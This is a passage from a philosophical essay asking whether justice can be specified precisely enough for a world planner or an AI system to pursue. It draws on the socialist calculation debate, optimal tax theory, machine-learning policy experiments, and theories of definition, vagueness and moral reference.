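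His insistence on a responsible agent remains useful to people who want justice for the world. He mocked the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, for promising paid holidays to everyone, including the peasant, the Eskimo and presumably the Abominable Snowman, without saying who had to provide them. The joke is unkind, but he found a real gap. Anyone who calls the world's distribution unjust should be able to say who ought to do what about it, so some claims of global injustice are incomplete until someone names the governments, firms or voters who have the duty.

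Hayek also supports only part of premise 4, which denies that greater knowledge could supply the missing specification. He wrote that a society of omniscient people would have no room for a conception of justice, because they would judge each action by its known effects and would presumably know how much each effect mattered compared with the others. He saw justice as an adaptation to ignorance that no scientific advance could wholly remove. But he treated the relative importance of different people's ends as something an omniscient being would know, whereas premise 4 implies that even such a being would find no answer to that question.

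## Would more knowledge or computing power settle what is just?

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner with enough information and computing power could run an economy as well as a market does, a question close to premise 4. AI has revived this argument, known as the socialist calculation debate. Both sides say much more about what a planner could know than about what the planner should aim for.

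### Solving the equations

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 by arguing that a state that owned every factory and machine would have no market prices for them, and so could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel and labour it used. Other economists had shown that the prices of an economy in balance are the solution to a large system of equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins replied that in practice nobody could solve thousands of equations at once.

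The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices without first solving the equations for supply and demand. It could start with any prices, then raise the price of each good that ran short and lower the price of each good that piled up, until supply matched demand. Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought even this was needlessly slow. He described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age and proposed to put the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them "in less than a second".

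Lange admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. He also thought that market prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions that the prices reflect. For long-term plans, he wanted planners to choose an objective function, a formula that scores every possible plan, and then use a computer to find the plan with the highest score. His example, given in brackets and without argument, was the growth of national income over a certain period. The plan with the highest growth might ruin one region to build up another, and the computer would still select it.

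Hayek (1945) had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that equations were beside the point. He agreed that if a planner had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But no planner has all that. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Such facts change constantly and disappear when officials add them up into statistics. Prices make it unnecessary to collect them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

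Hayek's solution to the logical problem is a condition of efficiency, which requires that the rate at which people would swap one good for another be the same everywhere, so that no further exchange could benefit both sides. Suppose two villagers share ten loaves and ten bottles of wine, and the amount of wine each would give for a loaf depends, in the same way for both, only on their ratio of loaves to bottles. The condition holds if each has five loaves and five bottles, but also if one has nine of each and the other has one of each. A planner who solved the equations perfectly would still have to choose between these two distributions.

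Hayek counted people's aims among the things a planner cannot know, since only individuals know how much their various ends matter to them. But a villager can't work out from knowing her own ends how much her hunger should count against her neighbour's wish for a tenth bottle. In a market, the weight each gets depends on what they can pay, which depends on what they owned to begin with.

### A better-informed planner

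AI has made Hayek's factual premise less secure. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn much local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and can process far more of it at once. They build a model of a head office and *N* local managers. Coordination by the head office multiplies the return on a manager's investment by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get alone. If the head office can keep track of only *K* of the local units, central ownership produces more in total whenever

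λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafes and α is 0.2. If the head office can follow only two cafes, coordination must multiply returns more than sixfold for this condition to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can follow all ten, a gain of about 24% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think early evidence fits the model. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. But Walmart still buys and sells at market prices, so its success shows that planning can work inside a market, which is less than Lange wanted.

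Hayek's followers reply that much of the information does not exist until people compete. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that computation cannot replace this process of discovery. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed. Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, however, argues that advances in computing matter to whether socialist planning is feasible. This dispute is empirical, and better computers could well strengthen the planners' case further.

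A planner would not learn what is just from either outcome. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig measure every arrangement by the total surplus it produces. Their model divides the surplus with a formula based on how much each party adds to the possible coalitions, but they use the formula to work out people's incentives and do not claim that the division is fair. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela consider only whether the chosen means would achieve the stated ends. This restriction is sensible for economists who want to show that socialism fails by its own standards, but it also means that a complete victory for either side would not refute premise 4.

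The famine of the early 1930s killed five million Ukrainians. Acemoglu (2023) argues that Stalin had enough information to prevent it but used that information to take as much grain as possible.

Some participants do discuss the goal. An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) asks how the programmers of a planning machine should value a human life, and whether the value should vary with age or productivity. It concludes that nobody could show one answer to be objectively correct. On the socialist side, Benanav (2025), in *Beyond Capitalism*, criticises economies that pursue a single criterion, such as profit. He wants elected boards to direct investment by several criteria at once, including ecology, care and free time, with the balance set by open political choice. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, the critic Evgeny Morozov objects that Benanav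 has detailed rules for balancing criteria but says much less about where the criteria come from. Morozov thinks people form their values partly by using new technology, so they cannot settle the criteria for judging it beforehand. If he is right, the goal could change while planners were pursuing it.

### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, treated the choice of goal as the central problem. They tried to explain why Americans had turned against city planners, educators and highway engineers just when these professions seemed to be getting good at their work. Earlier professionals had paved the streets and piped in clean water, which nearly everyone agreed needed doing. By the late 1960s the public was asking who gained and who lost from each project, and the professionals had no expert answer.

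Rittel and Webber called a problem "tame" if it is clear what the task is and when it is done. Their examples were solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. A "wicked" problem has neither feature. They used the word to mean tricky and resistant to treatment, not evil. They thought nearly all public policy issues were wicked, including the route of a freeway, the fight against crime and "the adjustment of a tax rate".

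Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, the first being that they have no definitive formulation. A planner who sets out to reduce poverty must decide whether the problem is low income, and if so, whether low income comes from a weak economy, poor schooling or bad health. Each diagnosis implies a remedy, so the planner cannot define the problem first and then look for solutions. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, because a planner can always try to do better and stops only when time, money or patience runs out. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false, and none of the many people entitled to judge them has the right to set the standard for everyone.

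Rittel and Webber's remark about optimisation models applies most directly to Lange. To use such a model, someone must specify the options, the limits and how to score the results. They wrote that setting up the options and "constructing the measure of performance is the wicked part of the problem". A faster computer speeds up only the search for the best score, which comes after someone has made these choices.

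They denied that a plural society has any "objective definition of equity", partly because social scientists had found no formula for the best state of society and no theory of which distribution of income or opportunity was best. A policy that solved a problem for one group could create one for another, and they saw no way to say which group was right. They thought handing the decision to experts would not help, because an expert who chooses between groups is promoting a private vision of the good, just as others in politics do.

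Several of the ten properties concern ignorance, however, so they do not support premise 4. Rittel and Webber complained that planners cannot trace all the later effects of a decision, and cannot build a freeway just to see how it works. A good enough simulation would reduce both difficulties. They also moved rather quickly from disagreement between groups to the conclusion that no group can be shown to be right. And the history they recount includes policy problems that were tame. Clean water affected who lived and who died, but people agreed on the goal, so engineers could work on the pipes. A world planner might find similar agreement about preventing famine, even if nobody can say what a just distribution of income is.

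### Choosing a tax rate

Since Rittel and Webber listed the adjustment of a tax rate among their wicked problems, tax theory is a good place to see how much of a problem knowledge can solve. Suppose that a government taxes all income at one flat rate, *t*, and hands the revenue back in equal payments to everyone. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* (2013), show that the best rate is

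*t* = (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *e*).

*e* measures how strongly incomes respond to tax. If *e* is 0.25, letting people keep 10% more of each extra dollar raises their incomes by about 2.5%. *g* is the value society places on a dollar shared in proportion to earnings, relative to a dollar shared equally. If *g* is 0.6, society would give up a dollar shared in proportion to earnings to get 60 cents shared equally.

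The formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a small increase in the tax rate, one that would raise one more dollar if nobody changed their behaviour. Society loses *g* when earners pay the dollar and gains 1 when everyone shares it, a net gain of 1 − *g*. But people also earn a little less, so the government loses *e* × *t*/(1 − *t*) dollars in revenue. The government should raise the rate until the gain equals the loss, and solving 1 − *g* = *e* × *t*/(1 − *t*) for *t* gives the formula.

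| Weight on earners' income | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *g* = 0.6 | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| *g* = 0 | 83% | 80% | 77% |

Economists can estimate *e*, but not *g*, by studying how incomes changed after past tax changes. With *e* fixed at 0.25, lowering *g* from 1 to 0 raises the best tax rate from 0% to 80%. With *g* fixed at 0.6, raising *e* from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the best rate only from 67% to 57%.

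Facts also make a large difference to the answer. In a 2012 review, Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz put the best available estimates of *e* between 0.12 and 0.40. If *g* is 0.6, that range gives tax rates from 77% down to 50%, a gap of 27 points. Two moderate citizens who prefer a *g* of 0.5 and 0.7 are only about 12 points apart when *e* is 0.25. So people with similar values could gain more from better estimates than from moral argument.

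The value of *g* also depends partly on facts. A utilitarian can calculate it from the spread of incomes and how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Someone who cares only about the worst off will set it at 0 if the worst off earn nothing. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva let the weights express ideas of fairness directly, so that a government could give more weight to people who are poor through bad luck than to people who choose not to work. A libertarian can choose weights that make the best redistributive tax zero. The tax formula keeps the same form in each case.

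Perfect knowledge would let each of these theories yield an exact tax rate, but the rates would still differ. The difficulty is narrower than Rittel and Webber implied, because tax theory can measure how well a policy satisfies each conception of justice it can express. It lacks only a factual test for choosing between those conceptions.

### Letting AI design the policy

Two experiments published in 2022 used machine learning to design economic policy. Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built the AI Economist, a simulated world in which artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill and learn by trial and error to earn more without working too hard. A second learning program sets the tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learned to avoid tax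 by alternating between high and low incomes. An early version of the study, released in 2020 with four workers, reported that the program achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than rival tax systems, including one based on Saez's formulas.

The measure behind the 16% was equality multiplied by productivity, with equality based on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality. An economy with output of 100 and equality of 0.5 scores 50, so it ranks below one with output of 80 and equality of 0.7, which scores 56. If the researchers had squared output before multiplying, the richer and less equal economy would have ranked higher, with 5,000 against 4,480. They also trained planners to maximize the sum of workers' well-being, with more weight given to those on low incomes. The program could find better taxes for either objective, but people had to supply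 both objectives.

In the other experiment, reported in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a formula for fairness. Four people played an investment game over ten rounds. One received 10 coins in each round, while the others each received the same sum, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution scheme paid it back. The researchers trained an AI system to design a scheme that would win as many votes as possible, using simulated players that imitated real ones. Real players then tried its scheme and human-designed alternatives, and a majority preferred the AI's. That scheme reduced the initial inequality of wealth and gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

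Winning votes is a different objective from being just. Whenever endowments were unequal, the game had one rich player and three poorer ones, so a scheme could win by pleasing the three at the expense of the one. Koster's team discussed this danger as a tyranny of the majority. The AI system learned what players would vote for, but the researchers chose votes as the test of a good scheme.

In a later simulation, *LLM Economist*, Seth Karten and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple workers with up to 100 language-model agents whose ages, jobs and incomes resembled census data. A language model set their tax brackets and achieved higher total welfare than Saez's solutions. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues (2025) used a game about a shared resource. They trained the planner to maximise the players'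 total return, and it produced a larger and more equal surplus. The players preferred a simpler version that the researchers could explain to them. The team had changed the planner's goal from votes in 2022 to total return in 2025, and training worked as well for the new goal as for the old one.

In *Aligned with Whom* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and the AI researcher Avital Balwit say that an AI system that served society perfectly would need a social welfare function, a rule that ranks states of society based on how each person fares. They regard this ideal as unattainable in practice and think an AI system would have to work from a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

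### How much of the quarrel is about facts?

Many apparent disputes about justice may be about consequences. The American economist Milton Friedman suggested in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that disinterested citizens disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different results. His example was the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both want the poor to earn a living wage, but they disagree about whether a legal minimum would achieve this or put people out of work. If Friedman was right, a much better forecaster could settle many political disputes without defining justice.

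Some evidence supports him. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave randomly chosen Americans accurate information about inequality and taxes. Support for the estate tax doubled among people who learned how few estates pay it. The information also made participants considerably more worried about inequality, but it barely changed their views on other taxes and benefits. Low trust in government explained part of this. Alberto Alesina, Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso found a similar result in 2018 when they gave people discouraging facts about poor children's chances of getting ahead. Both left-wing and right-wing participants became more pessimistic, but only the left-wing participants wanted more redistribution.

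Neither result proves that a difference in values remained. Someone who distrusts the government may expect it to waste the money, which is also a factual belief that evidence could change. Each experiment supplied only a few facts, while Friedman's claim concerns people who agree about all the relevant consequences. Nobody can run an experiment with such people, but Rawls gave reasons to expect that some disagreement would remain among them.

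In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls listed the "burdens of judgement", the reasons why careful, reasonable people disagree. One is that the evidence is complex and conflicting, which more knowledge would clearly help with. But people may agree on which considerations are relevant and still weigh them differently. Their concepts are vague in hard cases. Their life experience affects how they judge, and it varies greatly in a modern society. A question often has different kinds of moral considerations on both sides. Finally, no set of institutions has room for every value, so people have to choose which ones to give up. A planner with all the facts about a proposed tax would still face most of these difficulties.

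Professional philosophers offer a rough test of whether people who have studied the same arguments come to agree about justice. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them for the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. In political philosophy, about 44% accepted or leaned towards egalitarianism, 27% towards communitarianism, which gives more weight to shared traditions and community, and 13% towards libertarianism. The labels are crude, respondents could choose more than one, and philosophers may also disagree about economics. Still, years of training had not brought them to one conception of justice, and a shortage of statistics seems unlikely to be the main reason.

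In the same survey, about 62% of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. This is a difficulty for premise 4, because if moral realism is right, a much more intelligent reasoner might find a decisive argument about justice that everyone has missed. But nobody has yet found a way to check a value of *g* that is comparable to checking a mathematical proof line by line.

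## Does a policy need a definition of justice at all?

A doctor can tell that a patient has recovered without being able to define health. So the second premise of the definability objection, that a target must be specific enough to tell success from failure, does not by itself require a definition. Anyone who claims that a policy can't guide action without a definition of justice needs a further argument, and the oldest one comes from Socrates.

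### Socrates and the borrowed weapons

At the end of the first book of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates has just beaten Thrasymachus in an argument about whether injustice pays, but he is dissatisfied with himself. He compares himself to a glutton who snatches at each new dish before finishing the last, because he dropped the question of what justice is to ask whether it is a virtue and whether it makes people happy. He says he can hardly know either of those things if he doesn't know what justice is.

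In 1966, the British philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy in reasoning of this kind. Wolfsdorf (2004) quotes the charge in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*. Geach attributed two principles to Socrates, that you must be able to give a general criterion for a word to know you are applying it correctly, and that it is no use trying to reach the word's meaning through examples. Anyone who accepts both can never begin the search for a definition. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a formal definition.

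An earlier passage in the same book supports Geach. The old man Cephalus seems to think that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you his weapons and then goes mad. Cephalus agrees at once that it would not be just to give them back, so the definition fails. The two men agreed on this case even though neither had a better definition at the time.

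Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held the two principles. Some think he wanted a definition only for difficult cases, or as the mark of an expert. Wolfsdorf argues that the dialogues commit him to the stronger view that nobody can know a single instance of a virtue without its definition. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Plato against Geach. It argues that Plato tied knowledge to being able to explain, so it follows only that we cannot *know* an example is genuine before we have a general account. Examples could still help us find that account.

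If this is what Plato meant, the principle is little threat to policy. Legislators seldom know anything in so demanding a sense, so they act on well-supported beliefs. Socrates does the same in the *Crito*, when a friend urges him to escape from prison before his execution. He stays because he strongly believes that escaping would be unjust, though, as Wolfsdorf points out, he does not claim to know it.

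Geach held, however, that people who want to discuss something must agree either on some clear examples or on a criterion, because otherwise they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing. A policy for the world can therefore do without a definition of justice only if the people it affects agree on some clear examples of justice or injustice.

### Yellow and games

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that "good", the most important word in ethics, had no definition. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he compared it to "yellow". A physicist can describe the light that makes us see yellow, but that description is not what we mean by the word. Moore tested definitions of "good" by turning them into questions. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. People can seriously wonder whether pleasure is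 good, so he rejected that definition, and he thought every other would fail in the same way.

Moore thought "good" was indefinable, but he separated its meaning from the question of which things are good, and he was confident about some answers to that question. He wrote that the greatest goods we know of are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. He was much less confident that anyone could know which action was right, but this was because nobody can trace an action's effects far into the future, not because "good" lacks a definition.

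Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that no single feature defines all games. Chess has a winner and tennis takes skill, but nobody wins when a child throws a ball against a wall, and some dice games take no skill. Games resemble each other in overlapping ways, like members of a family. We explain the word "game" by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are called games.

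Wittgenstein also imagined someone who asks you to show the children a game. You teach them to gamble with dice, and he protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. His protest is fair even if he had never thought of dice. Similarly, if a government tells an official to distribute flood relief justly and he gives it all to his cousins, he has failed to carry out the instruction. Nobody needed a definition of justice to write the instruction or to see that he broke it. People can add an exact boundary later if one is useful. "One pace" was a usable measure of length before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres, and parliaments likewise set exact voting ages.

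But little depends on whether throwing a ball counts as a game, so people leave the boundaries of "game" vague. They argue over "justice", often about which cases are central.

### Concepts that people compete for

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His examples were art, democracy, social justice and a Christian life.

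He began with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. One team relies on fast bowling, another on accuracy, others on swerve or spin. There are no points and no judges. The champions are whichever team plays the game best, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to win over neutral spectators. They are competing over who plays best and over what playing well consists in. Gallie listed seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

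1. It praises an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement is "open", meaning that new circumstances may change what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All parties accept the authority of an exemplar, an original achievement or tradition that they are trying to continue.
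7. Competition between the parties plausibly helps to sustain or develop that achievement.

Justice meets the first five conditions fairly easily. To call something just is to praise it. A just economy might reward work, meet needs and honour agreements, and people rank these differently. The concept is also open to revision, since few people before the twentieth century had any reason to ask how countries should share the right to emit carbon dioxide.

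Gallie thought "social justice" unusual because he found only two descriptions of it. In the first, justice gives people of merit what they have earned. In the second, people co-operate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share the products so that everyone who co-operates has such a life. He saw the same contrast in two Gospel parables, one about servants rewarded for investing their master's money and the other about labourers who get a full day's wage for an hour's work. There are probably more than two descriptions, since Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka map six conceptions.

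The sixth condition is harder to meet. For democracy, Gallie pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, which many movements trace to the French Revolution, but he named no exemplar for social justice. This matters because he used the exemplar to answer the objection that the teams in his sport are deluded in thinking they are playing the same game. One team may simply be trying to bowl fast and the other to bowl straight, in which case neither has any reason to call the other wrong. A sceptic could likewise say that the libertarian has a theory of ownership and the socialist has a theory of need, and that they seem to disagree only because they both use the word "justice".

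The abolition of slavery is a plausible exemplar. A libertarian can admire it because people own themselves, a socialist because slave owners took the product of other people's labour, and a utilitarian because slavery caused enormous misery. Each can claim to be continuing the abolitionists' work.

Rival conceptions of justice also give different answers to the same practical questions. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka imagine redesigning COMPAS, a system that helps American judges estimate whether an offender will commit further crimes. A free-market version would put a price on liberty, much as bail already does. A socialist version would start from the needs that detention interrupts, such as earning a living and keeping a home. When the two versions give different results for a defendant, a court that must either detain or release that person cannot follow both.

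Incompatible demands don't prove a shared meaning, since two armies can want the same hill without disagreeing about what any word means. But armies don't persuade each other in the way Gallie describes. He imagines a wavering supporter who changes sides after seeing a rival team play superbly, because he realises that it has brought out something he always valued in the exemplar. Other supporters of his old team stay loyal, but the performance shakes them a little, and they think their team must now respond to it. The same evidence had some force for all of them but was decisive only for him. Political argument often works like this. A believer in free markets who watches medical bills ruin a hard-working neighbour may come to favour public insurance, while her friends merely concede that the case is awkward for them.

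Gallie's account partly supports the definability objection. He thought that scientific disputes usually end with a clear winner because scientists share general methods for deciding between hypotheses, and that disputes over essentially contested concepts never do. If so, more evidence would not bring everyone to one conception of justice. But Gallie denied that such disputes are irrational, and on his view a party to one can still have good reasons for its policy. His seventh condition also suggests a drawback to settling the matter by force, because a world planner who imposed one conception on everybody would end the competition that helps to improve all of them. Gallie admitted that the competition can do too much harm, for example when it produces savage political divisions.

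### How much is enough?

Even people who share one conception of justice may find its terms vague. Suppose a government accepts the sufficiency rule, which ranks outcomes by how few people fall below a set threshold. It has not decided how much is "enough", but it is considering the three poverty lines that the World Bank adopted in 2025 for countries at different income levels, which are $3.00, $4.20 and $8.30 a day. In a village of 100 people, 40 live on $2 a day, 30 on $4 and 30 on $7. The government can spend $135 a day. Plan A would raise 20 of the people on $2 to $8.75, and Plan B would raise all 30 people on $4 to $8.50.

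| People below the line | $3.00 | $4.20 | $8.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Plan A | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Plan B | 40 | 40 | 70 |

Each line is a precisification, an admissible way of making "enough" exact. In the 1970s the philosopher Kit Fine developed a theory on which a vague statement is definitely true if it is true on every precisification, definitely false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. By this standard Plan A is definitely more just than doing nothing, since it leaves fewer people below each of the three lines. Plan A does better than Plan B at the $3.00 line but worse at the other two, so neither plan is definitely more just than the other. The government can therefore reject inaction without deciding what "enough" means, but it cannot choose between the plans without deciding.

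The result depends on which readings count as admissible. If someone adds a line at $10, all 100 villagers fall below it under Plan A, just as they do with no policy, so Plan A is no longer better on every reading. There may be no exact point at which a line becomes too high to be a reasonable reading of "enough", so the set of readings the theory uses to handle this vague word may itself have a vague boundary.

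Timothy Williamson argued instead, in *Vagueness* (1994), that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. On this view there is a sum, perhaps $5.37 a day, at which a villager starts to have enough. The boundary depends on how people use the word "enough", in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If usage had been slightly different, the boundary would have moved without our noticing, so even a correct guess would be too lucky to count as knowledge.

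If Williamson is right, vagueness is a problem of knowledge, and premise 4 of the objection is wrong about it. The missing specification exists, and a mind that could follow exactly how usage fixes meaning might find it. That would be of limited help to a planner, because the discovery would be about the English word "enough" and would leave a villager on $5.36 no worse off. A sensible government would still choose its line for practical reasons, such as what it can afford and what food costs locally.

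Vagueness, then, weakly supports the definability objection on either theory. A much larger question is whether the word "justice" refers to something that investigators could discover.

### Could justice turn out to be like water?

People talked successfully about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemical composition. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam explained how with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its rivers. Most people judge that "water" refers to H2O when we use it and to XYZ when our twins do, even if neither community knows any chemistry. The substance that speakers have been in contact with fixes the reference, and a correct definition can come centuries later. The example also weakens Moore's test, since people could once seriously ask whether water was H2O.

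Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, argued in 1988 that moral words work in a similar way. Väyrynen quotes his condition in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For "good", at least some people must be fairly reliable at finding out about moral goodness, and their use of the word must reflect what they find. They can still make serious mistakes. Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy although they were badly wrong about space and time. Similarly, defenders of slavery may have been talking about what we call justice while self-interest distorted their judgement of it.

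If Boyd's theory covers "justice", the definability objection wrongly puts the definition before the inquiry. A definition would come late in the inquiry, as it did for water, and a more intelligent investigator would probably reach it sooner.

In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend an argument against Boyd that they first published in 1991. In their thought experiment, the use of moral words on Earth follows a property such as maximising happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it follows a property such as obeying rules that one could will as universal laws. Both communities use the words to decide what to do, and both resent people who act wrongly. An official from Earth says it would be just to punish an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, and an official from Moral Twin Earth says it would not. If moral words refer the way "water" does, the officials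 are talking about different properties, and both could be right. But most people feel strongly that the officials disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not refer the way "water" does, and they presented the argument as a revival of Moore's.

Boyd's defenders have several replies. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics of the Moral Twin Earth argument who accept the counterintuitive result that the two communities do not disagree. Jorn Sonderholm argued that the intuitions behind the argument are unreliable, but Horgan and Timmons deny this. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* draws on Aristotle for an account of moral language that avoids the problem.

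Väyrynen instead asks what happens when the two communities keep reasoning. If their views converge, they were very probably talking about one property, and Boyd's theory fits the intuition that they share a subject. If their views remain apart even without bias, the communities must differ in their starting beliefs, their methods or the role "good" plays in their lives. Then it is no longer obvious that they share a subject, so the intuition cannot refute Boyd.

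This is a reasonable defence of Boyd's theory, but it offers the planner less than Boyd's comparison with water suggested. It makes the existence of a single property to discover depend on whether unbiased people would converge, and nobody can observe the end of that process. Väyrynen notes that Boyd allowed that "good" might partly refer to each of two things if moral views developed towards incommensurable ways of living well. A planner who found this to be true of "justice" would have two targets and no fact to determine which one to use.

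Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, poses the problem using a single person. You wake in hospital after a spaceship crash, unsure which planet you come from. Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley seems clearly wrong to you. A nurse says your ship came from a planet where total happiness regulates moral words, so the crash must have damaged your moral judgement. Does her report settle that you should push him? *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also uses a single thinker's concepts to argue against causal theories of this kind.

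A superhuman researcher could produce something like the nurse's report. Finding out which property has guided people's use of "justice" takes history, linguistics and psychology, and a much more capable investigator would surely do it better than we can. If Boyd is right, this research, combined with further moral inquiry, could reveal what justice is. On Horgan and Timmons's view, a citizen could accept all the findings and still sensibly ask whether justice requires what they describe. Whether we could define justice this way therefore depends largely on who is right.

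Refuting Boyd's view would not establish premise 4, however. Moore believed in moral truths that no natural science could state, and on his view a better mind might come to see truths about justice by reflection, though it might struggle to prove them to us. Premise 4 is safest if moral judgements express commitments and don't describe anything, because then there are no truths about justice for even a perfect investigator to find.

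### Goals that nobody can write down

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a more practical version of the demand for a definition. Programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so Bostrom argued that programmers who wanted to give an AI system the goal of promoting it would have to define the word, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) adds that philosophers cannot even agree on how to paraphrase "justice" in other abstract words.

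Petersen then points out that other goals also lack a complete definition. Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It is unclear whether a staple counts as a paperclip, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it snaps at the first use. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but many would remain. People still manage to run paperclip factories, so a goal can be pursued without a complete definition.

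Bostrom and Petersen both think a system would have to learn any complex goal. Petersen calls the difficulty with this Hume's dilemma. If the system revises its final goal because the goal fails some standard, that standard was apparently its real goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it has changed without learning anything. His answer is that people fill in vague goals by making their beliefs and aims fit together. Someone who wants a happy life gradually works out what that involves, without a more basic goal to measure the answer against. The standard is coherence, which is firm enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

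A planner told to "be just" could look for the most coherent way to extend that vague instruction and a set of agreed cases, but coherence leaves too much open. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. A thoughtful libertarian and a thoughtful egalitarian can each have a consistent view that covers every case. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would also try to make its goals cohere with those of its designers and everyone else. He compares this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew and thought more. He put the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

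Bostrom favoured a learning model based on work by Daniel Dewey, in which a system keeps many possible scoring formulas, weights each by how likely it is to be right, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average score. Suppose a planner gives 60% weight to a formula based on need and 40% to one based on entitlement. A tax plan that scores 10 on need and 2 on entitlement averages 6.8, while one that scores 6 on need and 9 on entitlement averages 7.2, so the planner chooses the second without settling on a definition of justice. But as Petersen says, the method mostly defers the problem, because someone must still supply the criterion for judging which formula is likely to be right. The two scores must also share a scale. If the planner doubled every score for need, the first plan would average 12.8 and the second 10.8, reversing the choice.

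### Teaching justice by example

Language models provide a test of whether a learner can pick up a moral word from examples, as children do with the word "game" in Wittgenstein's account. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced a collection of moral examples with a separate part on justice. In one set, a volunteer at a homeless shelter has stopped giving a woman extra food. Stopping because she has found a job and a flat counts as reasonable, while stopping because she is pregnant does not. The best model at the time judged every example in a group correctly about 60% of the time on the ordinary test and 38% on a harder one, compared with about 6% for guessing. These scores show that a system without an explicit definition of justice had learned something about how to apply the word, though they are no guide to what today's much larger models can do.

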